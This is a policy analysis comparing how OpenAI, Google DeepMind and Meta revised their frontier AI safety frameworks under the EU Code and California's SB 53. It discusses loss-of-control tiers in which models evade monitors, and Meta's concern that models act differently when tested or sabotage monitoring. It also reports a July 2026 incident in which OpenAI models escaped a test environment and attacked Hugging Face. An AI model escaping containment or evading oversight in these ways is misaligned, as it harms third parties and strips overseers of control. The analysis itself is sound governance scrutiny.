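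A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and can do so without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards. It would have to announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and judge that the overall risk wouldn't meaningfully rise.

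### Which framework applied from January to May 2026?

SB 53 required OpenAI to have a published framework from 1 January 2026. OpenAI isn't known to have issued a separate one for California before 28 May, so the Preparedness Framework probably served as that framework until then. Nolan (2026) treated it as the binding text in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, her February report on a complaint. OpenAI told her it was confident it complied with SB 53. In the statements she reported, the company disputed the meaning of a clause in the Preparedness Framework, but not that the law obliged it to follow the document.

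The Preparedness Framework covered less than SB 53 in some areas and promised more in another. Its definition of severe harm started at thousands of casualties, while the statute's starts at just over 50. It had no thresholds for nuclear or radiological weapons, and it described how OpenAI responds to security breaches but not to the wider class of critical safety incidents. SB 53 doesn't require developers to halt development at any threshold, but OpenAI had promised to do so. If the Preparedness Framework was its SB 53 framework, California could have penalised OpenAI for breaking that promise.

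OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of 28 May seems to have removed the company's most detailed safeguards, and its promise to halt, from what California's Attorney General can enforce. OpenAI says the document is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps for the Code, which implies that a fuller version exists for the AI Office. OpenAI designed the document to meet "baseline legal requirements" and left practices that go further to the Preparedness Framework, which Nolan was describing as a voluntary commitment by July.

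The Frontier Governance Framework doesn't say that the Preparedness Framework's safeguards form part of it. A lawyer could argue that they do, because OpenAI writes that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it decides to deploy a model. Without an explicit statement, though, that argument looks weak. When OpenAI announced the new framework, it said that it had applied "relevant parts" of the Preparedness Framework to its regulatory obligations, but it did not list the parts it left out or explain why it left them out.

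### How the two texts compare

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework borrows wording from both the EU Code and SB 53. Its definition of loss of control begins with the Code's phrase about being unable to direct, modify or shut down a model, and ends with SB 53's list of crimes: murder, assault, extortion and theft. It also commits to "systemic risk modelling", in the Code's British spelling, though it uses the American spelling in "threat modeling" elsewhere.

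Some of this wording appeared a month later in xAI's June 2026 framework. Both companies review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", list "employee escalation" among the ways they learn of incidents, and use legal and compliance reviews to check that staff follow the framework. xAI probably worked from OpenAI's text, or both worked from a common draft. Some of the Code's influence on xAI may therefore have come through OpenAI.

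The table compares OpenAI's two frameworks, and the last column shows how the Frontier Governance Framework differs from the Preparedness Framework. Both remain in use, so a difference does not mean that OpenAI has stopped doing something.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework 2 | Frontier Governance Framework | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident | Broader |
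| Models covered | Any that might reach a new threshold, including some used only internally | Those the two laws cover, if released, and "in some cases" if used internally | Narrower |
| Risk areas | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Broader, partly in name only |
| Thresholds | High and Critical | Three tiers each, but none for manipulation | Nearly the same for biology and cyber |
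| Safeguards | Listed for each threshold | A general rule that the remaining risk must be acceptable | Looser |
| Halt to development | At Critical, until standards exist | No such rule | Looser |
| Lower safeguards if a competitor is careless | Allowed on three conditions | Not mentioned | Stricter |
| Outside testing | "Will" use third parties if OpenAI thinks it warranted and they are available | "May" consult outside experts | Looser |
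| Model reports | New reports if a significant change makes the old ones inapplicable | Updates after material changes, and a six-monthly check | Stricter |
| Changes to the text | Yearly review; leadership decides | Yearly assessment; published changelog for material updates | Stricter |
| Board oversight | A committee that can review decisions, and a board that can reverse them | The same committee and the board of OpenAI Ireland | Slightly stricter |

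OpenAI left its capability thresholds almost unchanged, even though it greatly lowered the figures for harm. If "thousands" of deaths means at least 2,000, the new figure is about 40 times lower, and the financial one is about 200 times lower. But the second tier for biological and chemical weapons repeats the wording of the old High threshold, and the third repeats that of Critical. The top two tiers for cyberattacks also closely match the old thresholds, except that a model at the second tier must now give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". A model that could help cause 60 deaths would still fall below the second tier in both areas if it couldn't remove a bottleneck in hacking or help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon.

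OpenAI also added a lowest tier, for models that give little more help than a search engine or only minor help to experts. In 2025 it had deleted the levels "low" and "medium" from the Preparedness Framework because it didn't use them to make decisions. The new tier may be there to complete the scale, since OpenAI doesn't say that it treats models in it any differently.

The Frontier Governance Framework returns nuclear and radiological weapons to OpenAI's list of risks, but OpenAI repeats its 2025 argument that it can't fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. The framework's second tier covers only biological and chemical threats, and its third covers only biological ones. OpenAI promises to keep researching nuclear and radiological weapons and talking to national security officials, much as it did when these weapons were on its list for further study.

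The difference in safeguards matters most. The Preparedness Framework specifies what OpenAI must do at each threshold, such as meet a given security standard before going further. Under the new framework, OpenAI assesses whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, with a safety margin, and won't deploy the model if it isn't. It has a new duty to write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. However, OpenAI no longer ties particular safeguards to particular tiers. The Code requires that link, so the version held by the AI Office may include it.

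OpenAI has gone further on outside testing in practice than in its framework. In November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it began letting assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The new framework does not prevent OpenAI from ending the arrangement.

### Reports, changes and the Irish board

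Before it deploys a model under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI compiles a report on what the model can do and, if a threshold is crossed, another on its safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework keeps this kind of reporting but renames the reports to match each law. It also adds a duty to reassess a model's risks and update the report as appropriate if OpenAI has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting those risks no longer holds. Further training, a new use of the model or a serious incident could provide such grounds.

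For its most capable models, OpenAI will also decide every six months whether the report needs an update. It won't consider one necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model under the Code. OpenAI releases models so frequently that the one-month exception could often apply. The promise to update covers only models subject to the EU's AI Act, so it is one of the clearest duties OpenAI took from the Code rather than SB 53.

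The procedure for changing the framework is also new. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and the leadership decides on them. OpenAI attached a twelve-point changelog in 2025 but didn't promise one for later versions. Under the new framework, OpenAI will publish a changelog within 30 days that records each material change and the reason for it. Its legal department, not the Safety Advisory Group, oversees the process and determines which updates the framework needs. OpenAI's lawyers may therefore have the most say over whether a change counts as material.

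Material updates go "for oversight" to the board committee that already supervises the Preparedness Framework and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that legally provides OpenAI's models in the EU. The Irish board also oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". The American company OpenAI OpCo is responsible for complying with SB 53.

The Irish board's role gives the AI Office an EU company with named directors to hold responsible. OpenAI doesn't say whether these directors can refuse an update or stop a release. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's American board can reverse the leadership's decisions. Unless another document gives the Irish directors a similar power, they may only be able to question decisions that colleagues in San Francisco have already made.

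### Harmful manipulation: a heading without a tier

The first version of the Preparedness Framework had a category for persuasion. A model at its Critical level could produce content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, and Goldman and Kahn (2025) made the removal their headline in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presented the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

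OpenAI said it didn't track persuasion because it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm and because many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would address these problems through its rules for model behavior, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. thezvi agreed that society has to respond too, but thought OpenAI should still track the capability, or at least have kept it on the list for further study.

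In May 2026 OpenAI brought manipulation back as one of the new framework's four risk areas. It defines manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. The Code covers this risk and SB 53 doesn't, so OpenAI almost certainly brought it back because of the Code.

The section on manipulation doesn't define a risk tier, although OpenAI writes there that "this risk tier" may change substantially. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". It says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three areas, but that its method for manipulation is still at an early stage. It expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before release, which is close to its 2025 argument for removing persuasion from the Preparedness Framework.

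OpenAI therefore added a heading for manipulation but very few new obligations. Its general rule against deploying a model with unacceptable risk covers manipulation in principle, but without a risk tier or a test, nobody could show that deploying a model had broken it. OpenAI was already monitoring influence operations before it restored the heading. There is some reason to rely on monitoring, because a campaign depends on how many accounts someone runs and whom they target, and testing one model in a laboratory won't reveal either. OpenAI could rely on monitoring and still state what level of abuse would lead it to restrict a model, but it hasn't.

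### Loss of control: tiers without safeguards

OpenAI did more on loss of control. In the Preparedness Framework, the relevant abilities were spread over the list for further study, with self-improvement as a separate tracked category. The new framework brings them together in three tiers:

- At tier 1, a model reliably completes tasks with many steps but falls well short of an expert, and deceives only in narrow situations when strongly prompted.
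- At tier 2, it does complex, sustained work about as well as an expert, and can reliably avoid detection, even by people who monitor its written reasoning.
- At tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is so stealthy that monitoring can't rule out that it is evading human control.

OpenAI says these tiers are exploratory "outside of risks related to AI self-improvement". But it doesn't mark which parts of the table cover self-improvement, so readers can't tell which parts are settled. The Preparedness Framework is much more specific. For instance, it classes a model as Critical if the model lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

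The tiers are also hard to apply because each combines skill with deception. A model might complete software projects as well as an expert, while testers find no sign that it can hide what it is doing. That model would be too capable for tier 1 but not deceptive enough for tier 2, so OpenAI would have to fall back on what it calls "a holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

Even so, OpenAI added a duty as well as a heading. It now says it estimates how likely and how severe a loss of control would be, and its rule on acceptable risk applies to the result. The new framework doesn't set out a response for each tier. The Preparedness Framework did list a potential response to long-range autonomy, which was a report on OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment, the problem of a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. Three months before the new framework appeared, OpenAI and its critics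 had disagreed about when the company had to have such safeguards.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it treated as having High capability for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model passed 80% of the scenarios in a test of complete attacks on a simulated network, against 53% for its predecessor, and met OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. But the security firm Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a separate set of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI said that it couldn't rule out High capability and applied the rating as a precaution.

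The Preparedness Framework lists safeguards for models rated High for cyberattacks. One entry requires safeguards against misalignment, to a High standard, for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, the framework says that a model could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

In the system card, OpenAI called that phrase "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both a High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, though it admitted that it lacked robust tests for autonomy and relied on substitutes. It promised to clarify the wording in future versions of the framework.

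The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. It argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already outperformed competitors on tests of autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode didn't find the wording ambiguous at all.

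OpenAI denied any violation. It told Nolan that the model had completed the company's full testing and governance process and had shown no long-range autonomy in the substitute tests or in the judgment of internal experts. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The framework's text favours the critics. OpenAI put the condition in the column on risk but not in the column on safeguards, where readers would look for it. Long before any model was in dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post about the April 2025 revision, also observed that cyber was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, since the two columns belong to the same row and the risk explains why the safeguards are there.

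The two readings differ mainly over the burden of proof. An appendix to the Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI meet the misalignment standard by showing, through tests, that a model can't act autonomously. The critics think OpenAI needed such evidence before it used GPT-5.3-Codex widely inside the company, while OpenAI thinks it could go ahead as long as nothing showed that the model was autonomous. OpenAI had no robust tests to show whether it was. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which checked the model's activity only afterward, wouldn't have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards.

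Adding the condition to the framework itself would have loosened it, and SB 53 would have required OpenAI to publish a justification if the change was material. OpenAI instead put the condition in a note near the end of a system card, where it counted as an interpretation. The note was public and included a reason, so outsiders lost little information. But a developer that can decide what its own rules mean when they first apply has more discretion than the text suggests.

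OpenAI isn't known to have amended the disputed clause since. The Frontier Governance Framework contains nothing like it, so since 28 May the clause has appeared only in the voluntary Preparedness Framework.

The question came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High for cyberattacks, and a more capable unreleased model. Nolan (2026) reported that month that the models had apparently worked independently for days. If so, they met the condition that OpenAI had read into the clause in February. Johnston asked "where are the safeguards now".

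### The revision announced in August 2026

Calvin and Johnston also told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston acknowledged that the threshold was vague. It refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face qualified.

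On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that an unreleased model called Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks, and that the company would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* described this as a rewrite. OpenAI gave no date or draft. It said only that the new version would bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, and would better reflect future models and the settings in which they operate.

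OpenAI did describe rules that it had already put in place:

- Software that runs code written by a model must be more strongly isolated from other systems, and riskier work must be kept off the internet.
- Automated monitors must watch all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, they must watch every use with tools.
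- If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Before the attack, OpenAI had not monitored every training run and test that used tools, and The Next Web reported that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

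OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. This was less than the halt the Preparedness Framework describes, because some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI could reply that in August it had found only that Astra might be Critical. The framework also requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, and OpenAI could say that its new rules specified them.

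OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to be rated Critical. The post still linked to the April 2025 framework, in which OpenAI had written that it expected to update the text "before reaching such a level with any model". OpenAI isn't known to have made that update, and it described the safeguards for a Critical model in the post instead. On 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, it released another Critical model to a small group of vetted customers.

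OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes safeguards for three stages: isolation during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. The next Preparedness Framework may follow this structure, but no new version had appeared by that date.

The new August rules cover the period before a model's release, where the Frontier Governance Framework is weakest. It applies "in some cases" to models used only inside OpenAI, and the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test. If OpenAI adds the rules to the Frontier Governance Framework, SB 53 will require it to follow them and to justify any material change, but if it adds them only to the Preparedness Framework, it can drop them later without giving California a reason.

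## What did Google DeepMind change after signing the Code, and Meta after refusing it?

Google and Meta are both large enough to fall under SB 53, but only Google signed the Code. If signing changed what developers wrote, Google's revisions should differ from Meta's on the subjects that only the Code covers. Google revised its framework in September 2025 and April 2026, and Meta had replaced its own by April 2026.

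### Google DeepMind's version 3.0

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* came out on 4 February 2025, five months before the Code. It set capability thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, all of which Google treated as risks of misuse. Once a model reached a threshold, Google couldn't release it to the general public until a governance body had approved a safety case, an argument that safeguards had made the risk low enough. A separate, exploratory section covered deceptive alignment, the risk that a model deliberately undermines human control.

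Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) reached version 3.0 on 22 September, seven weeks after the Code's duties began. The new version added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Google classes this as a misuse threshold, so it covers a person who uses a model to manipulate others, but not clearly a model that manipulates people for its own ends. Google calls the threshold exploratory but applies the same release rules to it as to its other misuse thresholds. Microsoft and OpenAI later added manipulation to their frameworks without setting a threshold for it.

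Google both weakened and strengthened its treatment of misalignment. Version 2.0 of its framework called automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning "an effective mitigation" for models that might be able to undermine human control, and said developers should test it with red teams. In version 3.0, Google called monitoring "one possible mitigation", described the whole section as "illustrative only", and removed the passage on testing. But it also stopped treating AI research purely as a misuse risk. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that a model able to speed up AI research could also act in ways nobody directed, and that developers would probably build such models into their own work.

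For this reason, Google extended the safety case to large internal deployments of models that reach an AI research threshold. This tightened the framework, but the lower of the two thresholds now requires that a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and that progress has sped up substantially as a result. Google may already have been using a model widely by the time it meets that threshold. In version 2.0 the wording was "can or has been used", so a model's ability to speed up research was enough.

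| Subject | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Exploratory threshold | Tightening |
| Releases that need an approved safety case | General public release | Any external deployment | Tightening |
| Large internal deployments | No safety case required | Safety case at the AI research thresholds | Tightening |
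| Faster AI research | Progress substantially faster, for example doubled | Progress substantially faster, with no figure | Loosening |
| Help with major cyberattacks | Cuts costs at least tenfold | "Sufficient uplift", with no figure | Loosening |
| Automated attacks on poorly defended organisations | Own threshold | None | Loosening |
| Hold on development | Possible if safeguards are inadequate | Not mentioned, but the risk of further development must be acceptable | Mixed |
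| Behaviour of other developers | Google's adoption of the framework "may depend" on it | Google may count rivals' weaker safeguards in favour of a release | Mixed |
| Who approves | Names three councils | "Appropriate governance function" | Loosening |

Google didn't cite the Code as a reason for any of these changes. Flynn and colleagues refer only in general terms to evolving best practice, and say the manipulation threshold builds on Google's own research. The framework doesn't mention the Code either.

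Google's wording suggests that it drew on the Code. Google promises to revisit the framework early if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy, or Google's adherence to it, "has been materially undermined", which is the Code's test for an early framework assessment. Google also says it will assess whether the framework is appropriate for managing "systemic risk", the EU's term, which it uses nowhere else in the document. Flynn and colleagues describe misaligned models as interfering with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down" them. The Code's definition of loss of control uses the same three verbs, which Microsoft later took from it.

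None of these phrases was in version 2.0. Together they are better evidence of the Code's influence than the manipulation threshold, because a company could independently decide to study manipulation but is unlikely to arrive at the same legal test by chance. California's law is a less likely source for version 3.0, because Newsom had not yet signed it when that version was published. But the bill was introduced in January 2025, according to AGORA, so Google could have anticipated it when extending the framework to internal deployments.

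### Version 3.1 and California

Google isn't known to have published a separate framework or an annex for SB 53. Version 3.0 therefore probably served as its California framework from 1 January 2026 until 17 April, when Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Future AGI gives the correct date for this update but the wrong version number, since Google DeepMind lists 3.1 as the latest version.

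Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google did not write a second document. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI, tentatively welcomes this decision. One advantage is that Google's detailed promises are in the text that California can enforce. The disadvantage is that Google has a reason to word all of them cautiously, since it has no voluntary policy in which to promise more.

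Google doesn't mention SB 53 by name in version 3.1. The only direct trace of the law is a footnote that links to Anthropic's page about its SB 53 framework. But several additions match the statute's list closely:

- Google now aims to protect model weights from "unauthorized modification" as well as theft (item 7).
- It describes how it decides whether a "substantial modification" has been made to a model, which is close to the statute's term for a change that requires a new public report (item 6).
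- It says it learns from detecting, responding to and reporting incidents (item 8).
- It adds a section on internal governance "designed to ensure the robust implementation" of its processes (item 9).

The Code probably influenced the new security standard. Google had recommended RAND Security Level 2 for models that reach a misuse threshold. It now recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The Code requires a signatory's security goal to cover both groups. The extra measures may include background checks, a dedicated team for insider risk, and round-the-clock incident response. Google can still accept weaker security if it judges this adequate, for instance because rivals protect similar models no better. It can also do so if it thinks the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. xAI removed a similar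 clause on expected benefits from its framework two months later.

Google also introduced tracked capability levels, including one for CBRN weapons. These are lower thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". They may be a response to SB 53's low threshold for catastrophic risk, but Google said only that it wanted to spot less extreme risks sooner. It gave no figure for either kind of harm. The GovAI reviewer considers the new levels good practice but says the framework doesn't explain how to tell significant harm from severe harm.

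The other tracked level covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to work out where and how it is deployed. Google took the definition almost word for word from version 2.0, which predates both laws. That version gave the level only as an illustration, and Google has now attached duties to it. Once a model reaches this level, Google will periodically assess the risk that it is misaligned, including the risk from high-risk internal deployments. If the remaining risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google will add further safeguards.

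This is the clearest tightening in version 3.1, though the reviewer finds the definition vague and doesn't know which tests Google would use. Google also dropped the higher of the two old levels, which covered models whose attempts to undermine control might escape monitoring.

Google also changed which internal deployments need approval. Version 3.0 covered "large scale" ones, and version 3.1 covers "high-risk" ones, such as using a model to build Google's security infrastructure or automate its AI research. A small team using a model for such work now needs approval, but a large deployment for ordinary office tasks may not. For the CBRN, cyber and manipulation thresholds, Google still requires deployment safeguards only for external use. It argues that background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with misuse by its own staff.

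The governance section is a single paragraph. In it, Google says it has defined and assigned responsibilities, and that it has legal, compliance and safety reviews and an escalation procedure. The GovAI reviewer points out that Google doesn't say who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. Version 2.0, from February 2025, had at least named three councils, including the AGI Safety Council, which was to periodically review how Google implemented the framework. The new section may satisfy SB 53, but it is less informative than the earlier version.

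Google's new changelog lists six changes, all additions or reorganisations. It doesn't mention that Google also loosened the framework in at least two ways. Google had promised to update the framework at least once a year, but now promises only to review it, which is all SB 53 requires. Google also made it harder for an updated model to trigger a new assessment, which the changelog describes only as "more detail on our risk management process".

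### When does an updated model need a new assessment?

Under version 3.0, Google assessed the risks of a new frontier model before its first external deployment. It promised to assess later versions again if they had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". That condition determined whether Google's February 2026 update to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer before answering, needed its own assessment.

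Read strictly, Google's framework required a new risk assessment whenever a model's performance improved materially, even if the model had not become more dangerous. But Google had also written that it need not repeat steps "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate", so it could argue that its earlier work on Gemini 3 still applied. The framework didn't specify how much new testing Google would need to support that argument.

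Version 3.1, published two months later, gives Google more discretion. It now requires a new assessment only if a model has gained materially in capability and Google believes the gain could undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. In the glossary, Google gives the example of a model that reaches a threshold its predecessor hadn't reached.

Under the old clause, an update that made a model much better at mathematics could trigger a new assessment for that gain alone. The new clause lets Google run lighter tests first and stop there if they show the model is still below its thresholds for weapons or hacking.

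There is a good case for this, because developers update models often, and fully assessing every improvement would take specialists away from the updates that matter. But Google has to judge whether a gain is dangerous before it runs the tests most likely to show that, and it says only that it "may" run the lighter tests.

The extra condition resembles the Code's rule that a signatory reassess a model when its case for accepting the risks may no longer hold. The Code may therefore have given Google a reason to loosen its earlier promise, as SB 53 gave Microsoft a reason to move from six-monthly to yearly reviews.

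Version 3.1 also allows Google to give a small number of trusted testers access to a model before completing the assessment, if the appropriate internal body considers the remaining risk acceptable.

### Meta's first framework

Meta's Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025) covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta started from catastrophic outcomes and worked back to threat scenarios, the steps by which someone could cause those outcomes. A model was a critical risk if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta couldn't mitigate this, in which case Meta would stop developing it. A model that gave significant help with a scenario without enabling it was a high risk, and Meta wouldn't release it until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate.

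Meta's framework came out in February 2025, and version 1.1 followed on 14 July, four days after the Code. There is little sign that the Code prompted it. AGORA's copy of version 1.1 still has the February date, and Meta describes it there as "the first iteration" of the framework. In 2026 Meta called the next version "the second iteration", so it apparently regarded version 1.1 as a minor correction. Version 1.1 also left out two of the Code's four named risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

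Meta isn't known to have published a separate document for SB 53 either, so version 1.1 was probably its California framework from January 2026 until Meta issued the successor. Version 1.1 fitted that law poorly too, because SB 53 also covers loss of control.

### The Advanced AI Scaling Framework

Meta was using its updated safety framework by 8 April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark, the first of its new Muse models. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had evaluated the model under this framework. Meta said its tests covered severe risks, the model's behaviour and its resistance to attack, both before and after it applied safeguards.

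| Subject | Version 1.1 | Version 2, 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Cyber, chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control | Tightening |
| High risk | Significant help towards a threat scenario | Deployment could "substantially contribute" to one | Mostly rewording |
| Critical risk | Model uniquely enables a scenario and the risk can't be mitigated | The same, or further development could substantially contribute to one | Tightening |
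| Response to critical risk | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" | Mixed |
| Access to a critical-risk model | A small number of experts | "Heightened access controls" | Loosening |
| Numerical tests | No definitive figures for dangerous help | Figures for cyber and biology | Tightening |
| Who decides | "A leadership team" | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Slight tightening |
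| Internal use | One of the kinds of release considered | Regular assessments, with summaries for authorities | Tightening |
| Open release | Meta intends to continue it | Possible, with tougher tests | Mixed |

Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't "direct, modify, contain, or shut down" AI systems and can't feasibly regain that ability. It looks for two failures that could lead to this. Tests may stop showing how a model will behave, either because AI development outpaces them or because the model recognises them and acts differently. Monitoring may also stop working because a model sabotages or evades it.

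Meta's change to its rule for critical risk is the hardest to classify. In version 1.1, Meta wrote that if a model reached that level and couldn't be mitigated, "we will stop development and implement the measures outlined in Table 1". The new version keeps the sentence but drops "stop development and". The practical effect is smaller than the deletion suggests, because Meta must still have working safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower before it continues development. The old rule also allowed Meta to resume if it found other barriers between the threat scenario and the catastrophe, added new scenarios to the framework and reassessed the model. The new table doesn't include that option.

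Neither law required Meta to delete those words, though SB 53 makes it riskier to promise a halt. Anthropic had dropped most of its pause commitment in February, and OpenAI left its promise to halt development out of its compliance framework in May. The timing suggests the companies may have had similar concerns, but Meta hasn't explained the deletion.

Meta became more specific about tests. For hacking, it starts with simple challenges that each involve a single target or puzzle. If a model solves fewer than 75% of them in every category, with ten attempts at each, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. Even a fairly weak model can reach 75%, since one that succeeded on 13% of single attempts would solve about that share of the challenges within ten tries (1 − 0.87^10). If a model reaches 75% in any category, Meta treats it as high-risk and won't deploy it as planned until it has tested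 the model on harder tasks. The rating stays high if, for example, the model then breaks into a realistic corporate network without setting off an alarm.

For biology, Meta gives an example based on BioTIER, which tests whether a model refuses requests for information that could help someone make a biological weapon. A model above moderate risk must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers try to get round its safeguards. This allows unsafe answers to as many as one in five direct requests, whereas xAI's old limit for restricted biology and chemistry questions was one in 20, though on a different set of questions. Meta may raise its figures for more capable models, and it also requires other evidence that the safeguards work. Even weak published limits give outsiders something to check, which xAI's framework has not done since June.

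Meta also promises a preparedness report on every frontier model it releases. The report will cover the risk assessment, the safeguards, undesirable behaviour such as scheming, and the reasons for releasing the model. Meta promises the report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which is less exact than SB 53, which requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model. If a model is likely to be more dangerous than earlier ones, Meta will also assess small trials with real users before they begin.

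Other passages follow California's law more closely. Meta will regularly assess catastrophic risk from internal use and give authorities a summary "as appropriate", which matches SB 53's quarterly summaries. If it redacts a report, it will explain why as far as it safely can, which the statute requires for frameworks. It is also developing a way for employees to report breaches anonymously and hear what was done about them.

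Meta put its Chief AI Officer in charge of the whole process, supported by a Director of Alignment and Risk who reports to him. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) identifies the officer as Alexandr Wang, under whom Meta is accelerating its work on AI. Naming the officers makes it clearer whom to hold responsible, but Wang oversees both the development of the models and the checks on them, which the Code discourages in large signatories. Meta also has a company-wide compliance function and board oversight, though.

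The change on open release has more to do with Meta's business. In 2025 Meta wrote that it intended "to continue to openly release models". In the new framework it still praises openness and allows for releasing weights, but no longer states that intention. If Meta considers an open release, it must assume that attackers will retrain the model, and must test how dangerous this could make it. Moving a model from closed to open release also requires an updated preparedness report. Meta was turning away from open models at the time, so the new wording may reflect a decision it had already made for commercial reasons.

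### Did signing the Code make a difference?

If signing the Code had caused Google's changes, we would expect Google to have gone further than Meta on subjects that only the Code covers. Similar changes on subjects that both the Code and SB 53 cover would show little about the Code's effect.

| Subject | Law that covers it | Google, signatory | Meta, not a signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Code | Added in September 2025 | Not among its three risk areas |
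| Measurable risk tiers | Code | Removed two figures from its thresholds | Added figures for cyber and biology |
| Loss of control | Both | Illustrative in 2025, with duties from April 2026 | Added by April 2026 |
| Internal use | Both | Reviews of high-risk deployments | Regular assessments and summaries |
| Protecting weights from insiders | Both | Added in April 2026 | Added by April 2026 |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Both | Covered since at least February 2025 | Not covered |
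| Public description of how models should behave | Neither | Not in the framework | Promised |

Only manipulation fits the prediction. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI added it to their frameworks after signing the Code, while Meta, which refused to sign, did not. But Amazon signed without adding manipulation to its public framework, and Google was already researching the subject.

Contrary to the prediction, Google removed some numbers after signing the Code, which requires measurable tiers, while Meta published more after refusing to sign. Google may have given the AI Office a version with precise tiers. If so, its public text understates the Code's effect.

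Meta is also an imperfect comparison because the AI Act still applies to it, and following parts of the Code would be an obvious way to comply. Meta's definition of loss of control uses the Code's three verbs and adds a fourth, "contain". Meta could have taken the three from the Code, or from Google or Microsoft, which had both used them by February 2026.

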